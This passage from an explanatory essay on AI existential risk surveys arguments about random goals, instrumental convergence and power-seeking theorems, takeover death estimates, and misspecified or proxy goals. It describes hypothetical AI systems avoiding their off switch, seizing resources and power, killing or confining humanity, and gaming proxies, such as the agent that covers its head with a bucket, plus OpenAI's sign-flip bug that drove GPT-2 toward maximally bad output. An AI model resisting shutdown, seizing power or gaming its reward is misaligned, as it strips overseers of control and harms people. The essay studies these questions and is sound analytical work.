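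His reasoning is fine for balls, but it has an odd consequence for our ten conditions. If we drew nine white balls in a row, the first answer would still give the tenth an even chance of being white, while the second would give it a chance of 10/11. Anyone who gives a good future a chance of 1 in 1,024 has to say that a world that had already met nine of the ten conditions would still have only an even chance of meeting the last. That is hard to believe, because some of the same people and institutions would be responsible for several of them.

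Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one AI disaster can make another more likely. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder but concentrates power, while distributing them widely spreads power but makes misuse easier. If two of our ten conditions were incompatible, all ten could never hold together. So if we know only that each condition has an even chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

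Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns against arguments of this form, despite his own pessimism. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Trump won it. Six 50% chances multiplied together come to about 1.6%, so the estimate for each stage can look generous while the total looks hopeless.

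Optimists can use the same trick. A catastrophe also requires several things to happen: someone builds the superintelligence, its goal conflicts with human survival, nobody notices in time, and the superintelligence wins. If we stretched this list to ten items and gave each an even chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,024.

### Every goal has an opposite

Good and bad goals have a symmetry that doesn't depend on how we list the possible worlds. Multiplying all the values of any utility function *U* by −1 gives a function, −*U*, that ranks outcomes in the opposite order. The opposite of the coffee robot's function assigns −10 to hot coffee, −4 to lukewarm coffee and 0 to no coffee, so a robot with that function would most prefer no coffee.

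Reversing a utility function's signs twice restores the original, so utility functions come in pairs, *U* and −*U*. If one favors human welfare, the other opposes human welfare to the same degree. If a random process picked each function as often as its opposite, it would produce benevolent and hostile systems equally often. Picking opposites equally often is an extra assumption, but a fairly natural one for a random process, because a program that computes −*U* needs only one more minus sign than a program that computes *U*.

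This is probably the best argument for symmetry in probability, but while it makes benevolence and hostility equally likely, it doesn't establish how likely either is. Each could have a probability of 40% or of one in a million, because many goals may be indifferent to people. The opposite of an indifferent goal is also indifferent. For example, the opposite of wanting coffee is wanting no coffee, and neither has anything to do with whether people live or die. Most of the goals we could write down at random seem to be of this kind, whether they concern the temperature of a lake or the number of paperclips in a warehouse.

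### A reversed sign at OpenAI

Real developers aim at goals they think are good, so they don't treat a goal and its opposite alike. But they can still train a model toward the opposite goal by accident. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which this happened.

The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, using human ratings. One task was to continue a piece of text in a positive tone. People chose the best of each set of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward function. They also included a KL penalty for straying too far from the original model's writing, which kept the text readable.

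Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. In simplified form, if *r* is the reward and *K* is the penalty, the researchers wanted the model to maximize *r* − *K*. Reversing the whole expression gives −*r* + *K*, which encourages the model to stray from natural language as far as it can. OpenAI notes that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals canceled out for *K* and left

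−*r* − *K*

The model therefore kept writing natural English while training pushed it toward the worst possible ratings. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* says that its anonymous author had assumed an AI would produce something worse than extinction only through "some form of negative miracle", but became less sure after the OpenAI incident. The worry is reasonable, because a reward function that can identify what people like best can also identify what they like least, and a single wrong sign would make a system pursue what they like least. A random goal would almost never be so exactly opposed to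 what people want.

But we can't tell from the incident how often this happens, and anyone who had read the output during training would have seen that something was wrong. OpenAI suggested letting any of the people rating the text stop a training run. The same project also had a failure that wasn't the opposite of what the researchers wanted. When they trained GPT-2 to summarize articles, it learned mostly to copy whole sentences, because the raters preferred that. The copied summaries were usually accurate, but they weren't what the researchers had in mind.

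### What the indifferent systems decide

We can now say what follows if goals really are random and each is as likely as its opposite. Let *a* be the probability that a system is benevolent. The probability that it is hostile is also *a*, and the probability that it is indifferent is 1 − 2*a*. Let *s* be the share of indifferent systems that people would survive. If people survive every benevolent system and no hostile one, the chance of survival is

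*a* + (1 − 2*a*)*s*

and the chance of catastrophe is

*a* + (1 − 2*a*)(1 − *s*)

The chances of good and bad outcomes are equal only if *s* = 1/2 or there are no indifferent systems. In the earlier example of a hundred superintelligences, the chance of survival was 1% or 99% depending only on *s*. So not knowing the goal doesn't justify assuming either even odds or near-certain catastrophe.

A cure for disease is less likely than human survival. An indifferent system that left people alone would not cure their diseases unless doing so happened to serve some other purpose.

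*s* depends on what a powerful system would do to the people around it while pursuing a goal that doesn't involve them. We can reason about that without knowing what the goal is, so we don't have to apply the principle of indifference again and set *s* to 1/2.

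## Why would a system indifferent to people harm them?

A superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would not be hostile to people. But it could calculate more digits with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. If nearly every goal gives a system similar reasons to gather resources and resist control, few indifferent systems would leave people alone, and *s* would be low.

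The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which aimed to show that an AI system with harmless goals could still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from change, defend themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because he thought they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

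Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the argument instrumental convergence. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to file a tax return, but people file them because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with most other things they want. Similarly, Bostrom thinks an agent with almost any final goal is more likely to achieve it if the agent survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources.

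He allows for many exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not care what happens to any one copy. An agent might change its own goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. More intelligence can also take more resources than it is worth. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

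Of these five instrumental goals, acquiring resources threatens people most directly, because people depend on many of the same resources. Even a system with a modest goal might not stop once it had enough. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent loses nothing by acquiring more resources and has nothing better to do, it could go on acquiring them forever. Bostrom adds that an agent without easy ways to gather resources, or with rivals as powerful as itself, may not find it worthwhile to expand.

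A superintelligence calculating pi might treat people well as long as cooperating with them produced the most digits. But Bostrom warns that its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

### Eighteen arrangements out of twenty-four

Bostrom's argument is informal, and it doesn't tell us how many goals have these consequences. A toy case shows how we might count them.

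A robot stands beside its own off switch. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can walk into a hallway and from there into the kitchen, the garage or the garden, where it will stay forever. The robot assigns the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four endings, but we don't know which ending gets which value.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the values. If all are equally likely, each of the four endings is the robot's favorite in 6 of them. The robot switches itself off in the 6 cases where being switched off is its favorite, and avoids the switch in the other 18. It therefore has a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown, even though we assumed nothing about whether it fears death. This happens because three of the four endings require avoiding the switch.

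The same thing happens if we pair each goal with its opposite. Swapping 3 with 0 and 2 with 1 reverses a robot's preferences and divides the 24 arrangements into 12 pairs. In 6 of the pairs, one robot likes being off best and its opposite likes it least, so one uses the switch and the other avoids it. In the other 6, being off is worth 1 to one robot and 2 to its opposite. Both like something else better, so both avoid the switch. No pair contains two robots that switch themselves off. A symmetric spread of goals can therefore produce lopsided behavior.

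### A theorem about power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general version of this result. Their agents move between a finite number of states, collect a reward in each state they visit, and always act optimally for their reward function. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

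They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Someone with money has a good deal of it, and someone in handcuffs has little. To measure the power of an agent in state *x*, they draw a reward function *R* from some probability distribution and calculate

POWER(*x*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*x*, γ) − *R*(*x*)]

Here *V*(*x*, γ) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect from *x* onward, and E is the average over the reward functions we might draw. The formula subtracts *R*(*x*) because an agent already in *x* gets this reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

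We can apply this to the robot by averaging over its 24 possible sets of values. Being off has a power of 1.5, the average of 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the robot has to take whatever value that state has. The hallway has a power of 2.75, because from there the robot can pick the best of three rooms, which is worth 3 in 18 cases and 2 in the other 6.

The main theorem covers agents that care about their average reward in the long run. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of long-run outcomes. *A* contains a copy of *B* if we can turn *B* into part of *A* by swapping some states with others. In the toy case, *A* is staying in any one of the three rooms and *B* is staying off, so we only have to swap being off with being in the kitchen. The theorem also requires that *A* and *B* share no states with the agent's other worthwhile long-run outcomes.

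Now take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Let *N*(*A*) be the number of arrangements in which *A* contains a best outcome and *B* does not, and let *N*(*B*) be the number in which *B* contains one and *A* does not. The theorem states that

*N*(*A*) ≥ *N*(*B*)

Turner and colleagues write this as P(*A*) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(*B*), where P is the probability that a set contains a best outcome. For the robot, the inequality is 18 ≥ 6.

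The theorem guarantees only that *A* does at least as well as *B*, but the margin can be larger. Turner's later paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proves that in one of the original examples, at least three quarters of the arrangements favor avoiding shutdown, the same proportion as in our toy case. The imbalance could be far greater in richer environments. When a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive can lead to thousands of outcomes. The later paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

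Turner and colleagues point out that their reasoning applies to more than shutdown. For most reward functions, a robot has no reason to stay forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, since there are so many other spots. But it can walk across that spot and keep going, whereas it can't come back from being switched off, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

They also acknowledge several gaps between the theorem and the real world. Their agents act perfectly, which real systems rarely do. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they don't yet know when seeking power involves taking it from someone else.

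### Options that power can't rank

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a version that relies less on the details of the environment. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of several final outcomes. We don't know its utility function *u*, so we draw *u* at random. Tarsney requires *u* to be as likely as any function we get by rearranging its values among the outcomes. The draw must also give every region of possible utility functions a positive probability, and give zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally.

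Tarsney defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If an option expands the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival usually gives an agent more power by these definitions, because a surviving agent can generally either do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened without it, or do something else.

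But real choices tend to open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that such choices can't all be ranked by how much power they give the agent. Suppose there are four final outcomes and the agent can take one of two paths. On the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. On the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

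An agent that is hard to please assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. The first path gives it an expected value of 1/3 and the second gives it 1/2, so it takes the second. An easily pleased agent assigns 0 to a single outcome and 1 to the rest. It can avoid the bad outcome on the first path, for an expected value of 1, while the second gives it 5/6, so it takes the first. Neither path offers more power in a sense that predicts both agents' choices. To know which path a random agent would probably take, we have to know whether most agents are hard to please or easily pleased, and we can't infer that from the assumption of symmetry.

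If every choice were of this kind, convergence would predict little. But Tarsney thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, it can't do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get such power, unless it already expected to do well without it. But if many powerful agents kept one another in check, convergence might predict little about any of them. So Tarsney's argument is strongest when applied to the kind of superintelligence that pessimists have in mind, one that could overpower everyone else.

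### Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds less convergence than Tarsney does. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. The draw gives no possible world an advantage over another, and how much Sia values one world is independent of how much she values the rest. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two single acts. Similarly, the toy robot is as likely to prefer being off to being in the kitchen as the other way around.

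Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

Gallow shows that an agent with a bias toward having more choices might not try to stay alive. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. Because playing leads to more choices, Sia is more likely to play than to stay safe if her desires are random.

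He also distinguishes being more likely from being likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Even if Sia were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she might be unlikely to do either.

Gallow's results depend heavily on his assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are unrelated. If she values a world with a million paperclips, we learn nothing about how she values a world with a million and one. Most goals that people have worried about aren't like this. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values similar worlds similarly, and more steel helps it in nearly all of them. But Gallow is right that we can't get this conclusion from randomness alone. We have to assume something about the agent's desires.

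Even the bias toward preserving one's desires is open to dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents have no general tendency to preserve their goals. Once an agent gives up a goal, it no longer has that goal, so giving it up doesn't mean failing to pursue a goal it has.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

None of these results is yet about people coming to harm. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that arguments for catastrophe run together three claims:

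- Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he does pursue it, since he hopes to get paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he would get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he doesn't think this is only because they expect to fail.

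Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can want power without destroying its competitors, because it may value their people at least modestly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more generally to picturing an intelligent agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal. On its account, having many values is part of what makes intelligence adaptable, so a superintelligence would still have many.

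These are good reasons to reject a quick inference from "power is useful" to "AI will seize it", but they are less reassuring about a system that really is indifferent to people. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about others, which such a system by definition does not. Having many values doesn't help unless at least one of them concerns people. A robot that values coffee, chess and clean floors could still run someone over. Thorstad's example therefore gives us more reason to doubt that most AI systems would be indifferent than to expect indifferent ones to be harmless.

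An indifferent system might still have selfish reasons not to seize power. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. If Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, conquering the world first would delay the milk. A power grab makes sense only for an agent whose goals are large or long-lasting enough to outweigh the drawbacks. Those drawbacks might be very small for a superintelligence, but Gallow warns against assuming so, since what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants.

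### Counting sheep

Thorstad also attacks the counting in Turner's theorem. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. In his version Dreamland replaces shutdown, but the effect is easier to see if we keep the toy robot's off switch and add eight dream states.

Eight of the 12 possible endings are now in Dreamland. If we assign 12 different values at random, the robot's favorite ending is a dream with probability 8/12, or about 67%, so the robot will probably go to Dreamland. The chance that it ends up in one of the three rooms falls from 75% to 3/12, or 25%. Adding more dreams would bring the probability of Dreamland as close to 100% as we like.

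Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. If they accept that real AI systems would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy fix, and the danger disappears. If they say that an intelligent agent would see all the dreams as much the same and value them about equally, they are no longer counting states, so they can't conclude that an agent would avoid shutdown just because it is one state among many.

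The second answer is surely better, and it means that the result depends on how we list the possibilities, as it did when we divided the future into good and bad worlds. So the figure of 18 out of 24 should not make anyone 75% confident that a real system would resist shutdown.

Dreamland does less damage to the original argument of Omohundro and Bostrom, which never depended on counting rooms. A robot whose goal is to have hot coffee on the table avoids its off switch because it can't make coffee while it is off. Adding a million dreams gives it no reason to enter any of them, because its goal is about the world outside its own head and no dream puts coffee on the table.

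### The goals an agent could easily have had

Thorstad has a further objection, which applies even if we know the right way to count. Suppose our robot values being off at 3. Although 18 of the 24 arrangements of its values would make it avoid the switch, this robot will switch itself off, because it acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them.

The other arrangements matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 ways to distribute these numbers among the acts, 18 would make him a criminal, the same proportion as for the robot. But his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some sets of values far more likely than others, so nobody would conclude that he had a 75%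 chance of turning to crime, or that only luck made him a decent person.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say some arrangements may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage a bad kind of power-seeking. Thorstad is more hopeful. He expects a superintelligence with reasonably good training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. We can't determine from the theorem or the old lady example whether training works that well, because that depends on how people build AI.

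We should therefore treat instrumental convergence as a conditional claim. If a system has lasting goals in the outside world, gives no weight to people and can gain overwhelming power while giving up little, it has good reason to take that power. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem, and none of these critics refutes it. But we can't infer from it how likely anyone is to build such a system. Tarsney likewise says that his own results don't show that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random. He adds that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent having power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about.

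### Atoms and rivals

A system could also take a great deal of power without killing anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza, in Tarsney's sense, and nobody loses by it. But he thinks that when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power must come at least partly at another's expense.

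Soares thinks that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone, and gives several reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The first is that living things contain energy. There is far more energy elsewhere, but an indifferent system could use both people and asteroids, as long as it got more energy out of people than it spent collecting it. It could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the sun with machinery to capture its light, Earth would freeze.

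People might also become a threat. They could never defeat a superintelligence themselves, but they have just shown that they can build one, and the next one might be a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of people than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building it.

Soares doesn't expect trade to save people from an indifferent AI. People keep cows because nobody yet knows how to turn the same matter into something more useful. The horse population fell sharply after the car was invented, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. Soares believes that a capable enough AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment.

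### A trillionth of the resources

Paul Christiano replied to Soares that this argument ignores how little an AI would give up by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. One trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honoring gods they don't believe in. If an AI cared about people even that much, it would have reason to let them live.

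Another participant in the discussion made a similar point about rivals. An AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human and still use only a tiny part of its resources.

Soares answered that he was describing an AI with no concern for people at all. He thinks giving an AI a slight concern for people would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling people, but he expects such an AI to replace people with a version it likes better, which he counts as killing them.

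Christiano's figures are guesses, but the comparison seems right, because a system that controls much more than one planet gives up very little by leaving that planet alone. As he recognizes, though, small preferences can also work against people. If sparing people takes almost no resources, a slight dislike would be enough to doom them. As we saw, a random process picks each goal as often as its opposite, so it would produce slight dislike as often as slight concern. Christiano therefore needs a reason to expect concern to be more common. He suggests that an AI might come to care a little about the civilization that created it, or might have something to gain by cooperating.

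Even so, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. He worried more about several AI systems at war with one another than about Soares's indifferent AI. A delay of a few days could decide a war, though it hardly matters to a system that already controls everything. A relatively weak AI might also kill people because it couldn't be sure of beating them otherwise.

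Another commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together, these give a 33% chance of extinction after a takeover. The commenter later lowered the first figure to about 20%, which reduces the chance of extinction to about 13% if the two-thirds estimate still holds. These are rough guesses, but someone who accepts them can expect an AI to seize power and still think that people would probably survive.

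### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

One can also argue for coexistence from how species treat one another. People could probably wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate their crops. They mostly avoid jellyfish, since swimming elsewhere is easier than killing them all, and they rarely think about plankton. On this view, conflicting goals have usually led to cooperation, avoidance or indifference, and a superintelligence would probably treat people in one of these ways too. Greater capability makes it easier to exterminate a nuisance, but also easier to avoid it or trade with it, so capability alone doesn't favor extermination.

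A stronger party doesn't always destroy a weaker one, and people leave many species alone. But most of those species live where people have little reason to build anything. Species whose forests people wanted for farmland did much worse, usually without anyone wishing them harm. Bees are safe partly because people can't yet pollinate all their crops more cheaply without them. Greater capability makes it easier for a system to trade with people, but it also makes it easier to replace them, as people replaced horses with machines.

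The argument that an indifferent system would spare people is strongest for AI systems with limited ambitions, or for a world in which several systems and human governments keep one another in check, and weakest for a single system that wants as many resources as it can get. We can't tell which of these cases to expect by counting how many species people have spared.

Survival would not be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe either. Some people in the discussion of Soares's post suggested that an AI might keep humanity in a zoo, or that aliens might pay it to do so. The people in the zoo would survive without any say over what happened next.

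In our earlier example of 100 superintelligences, one was benevolent, one was hostile and 98 were indifferent. Suppose 60 of the indifferent systems spared people's lives, but only 10 of those 60 left people in charge of their own future. People would survive 61 of the 100 systems, counting the benevolent one, but 89 would still bring about an existential catastrophe.

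## Why is a beneficial goal hard to specify?

Developers don't pick goals at random, and hardly anyone wants to build a superintelligence that is indifferent to people. They could still build one by leaving something out when they try to describe a good goal. Thorstad quotes a 2019 example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all of the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given everyone alive several kinds of tumor, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

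The goal in this story covers cancer and speed but leaves out consent and the health of the people the system experiments on, so the system harms them without being hostile or making mistakes about biology. We could add a rule against giving people tumors, but then the fastest method might be to seize every hospital and experiment on the patients. We could require consent, but the system might bully people into giving it. Even the word "cure" causes trouble, because if the goal is that nobody has cancer, killing everyone achieves it. Few goals are as plainly good as curing cancer, but anyone who wishes for it is relying on the system to respect many things they didn't mention.

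*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying an AI's goal to writing a contract. People drafting a contract can't foresee everything, so they leave gaps and often expect a court to fill them later. A builder whose contract doesn't mention the neighbour's fence still won't knock it down, because the law and ordinary decency cover what the contract leaves out. An optimiser has nothing comparable to fill the gaps in its goal unless its designers supply it.

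Designers therefore usually give a system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Some tasks avoid this problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, which are exactly what the user wants. For most other tasks, the proxy differs from the real objective, and more capable models can exploit subtler differences.

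### One thing left out

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a small gap between a mind's values and ours could ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether it really does either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He concludes that losing any one of several values, though not all, would be "a single blow" that destroys everything else of worth.

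Yudkowsky would welcome a future of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine. But, as with the purple whales, he expects such a future only if something is working to bring it about. He regards the human taste for novelty as an accident of evolution, and he expects most optimisers to explore only as long as exploring is useful and then to repeat the best option they have found.

*Complexity of value* illustrates the claim with a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. But this analogy assumes what it is meant to show. A phone number is useless if one digit is wrong, and we need to know whether human values are like that or more like a dinner, which is still mostly there when a tenth of it is missing.

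### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this worry into a mathematical model. A state *s* of the world consists of *L* attributes that a person cares about, such as health or free time. The person's utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *k* has a minimum value *b*ₖ.

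The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can get. If the robot settles on a final state *s*\*, every attribute *k* that the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor:

*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ

The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and get a higher score. It therefore couldn't have finished optimizing. The robot is indifferent to the omitted attribute, and takes resources from it for the same reason that a superintelligence might take them from people.

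This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. For any level of utility *u*, however low, if the set of possible states at least that good is compact, then maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Compactness here loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Without it, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

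Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. Optimizing this proxy raises utility at first, which looks like success, but utility then levels off and falls.

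In the best outcome, each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement and no attribute can go below zero, those two end up at about 7.1 each and the others at zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is a real loss but still 70% of the best possible total.

### Twelve units and three goods

A smaller example shows why some omissions are much worse than others. Suppose a robot divides twelve units of resources among people's health, freedom and friendships, and that welfare is the three amounts multiplied together. The best split is four units each:

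4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Now suppose the designers forget friendship, so the robot maximizes health times freedom. It gives six units to each of those and none to friendship:

6 × 6 × 0 = 0

Suppose instead that welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The best split is still four each:

√4 + √4 + √4 = 6

If the designers forget friendship again, the robot again chooses six, six and zero:

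√6 + √6 + √0 ≈ 4.9

The designers make the same mistake in both cases and the robot responds with the same split, but people lose everything in one case and about 18% in the other. The size of the loss depends on whether the goods can replace one another. No amount of health and freedom makes up for having no friends when we multiply, but more health and freedom makes up for most of the loss when we add square roots.

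Real goods vary in the same way. Extra food is useless to someone with no air, but someone who can't play chess can still enjoy more music. Yudkowsky in effect claims that several human values are like air, in that the others are worthless without them. This is convincing for consciousness if nothing can be good or bad in a universe where no one is conscious. It is less convincing for boredom, because a perfect moment repeated forever might still be worth something, even if much less than a varied life. Russell's example is closer to air, since a cure for cancer is little use to people who died in its trials.

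The outcome would be better if something outside the robot's control guaranteed two units of friendship. The robot would then choose five, five and two, and the product would be 50 rather than 0. Laws and rights could therefore make an incomplete goal much safer if the system couldn't override them, but a superintelligence might be able to.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

A goal that includes all three goods can also fail. Suppose the robot maximizes their sum, with health weighted ten times as heavily as freedom or friendship. Each unit adds the most to the score when spent on health, so the robot spends all twelve on health. The product is again zero, and the sum of the square roots is about 3.5, which is worse than when the designers forgot friendship.

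Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues study goals of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They credit the philosopher Sven Neth with pointing out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only proxies that leave something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when maximizing a proxy is harmful. Cross and colleagues call an outcome optimizing if nobody can increase one attribute without decreasing another. They prove that if the attributes are bounded and some optimizing outcome is terrible by human standards, then some proxy counts every attribute and still leads to an outcome that bad. In our example, spending everything on health is such an outcome.

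They also consider an agent that agrees with people about the value of almost every state of the world. A computer controls two railroad switches, with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last makes two trains crash. The computer assigns the same values to the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so it chooses the crash.

They prove that in a continuous world, an agent can disagree with people about an arbitrarily small share of states and still have a goal that leads to the worst possible outcome. But they show only that such goals exist, and they expect that with strict enough training, the most natural goals would be well aligned. To say how likely a bad goal is, we would need to know how training selects among goals. They consider assuming that simpler goals are more likely, but the answer then depends on which programming language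 we use to measure simplicity, just as the chance of a good future depended on how we divided up the possible futures.

A stronger guarantee, that the agent's values never differ from ours by more than *ε* in any state, would rule out the worst cases. The state it likes best could then be at most 2*ε* worse for us than our favorite, because it can overrate its choice by at most *ε* and underrate ours by at most *ε*. With *ε* = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, we would lose at most 0.1. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a plain-language account of the same research, mentions a guarantee of this kind but expresses doubt that anyone could enforce it in every state.

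### Faces without noses

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks that examples like Yudkowsky's, which leave out one value entirely, show the wrong kind of error. She thinks a system that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get many values slightly wrong. A human face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks people who try to write down human values from memory make a similar mistake when they leave out boredom.

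She adds that people differ in their values, and that one person might reach different conclusions after thinking for longer. So a system's values only need to fall somewhere within a range of acceptable ones. Nobody knows how wide that range is or how close training can get to it.

This is a good reply to the idea that someone will forget to include boredom. But an image generator produces typical faces, while an optimiser looks for the option with the highest score. The image that a face detector rates highest, out of all possible images, might not be a face. The railroad computer is also mostly right, but optimisation leads it to the one thing it has wrong. So Grace's argument is stronger for systems that imitate people than for systems that search hard for the best outcome. She also doubts that real systems will optimise so thoroughly, partly because companies have little reason to build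 something that does so much damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong.

Designers could also limit the search deliberately. Cross and colleagues favor quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-rated options instead of always taking the highest-rated one. Suppose one of a thousand options is a disaster that the system mistakenly rates highest. An optimiser always picks it, but a quantilizer that picks from the top hundred does so only 1% of the time.

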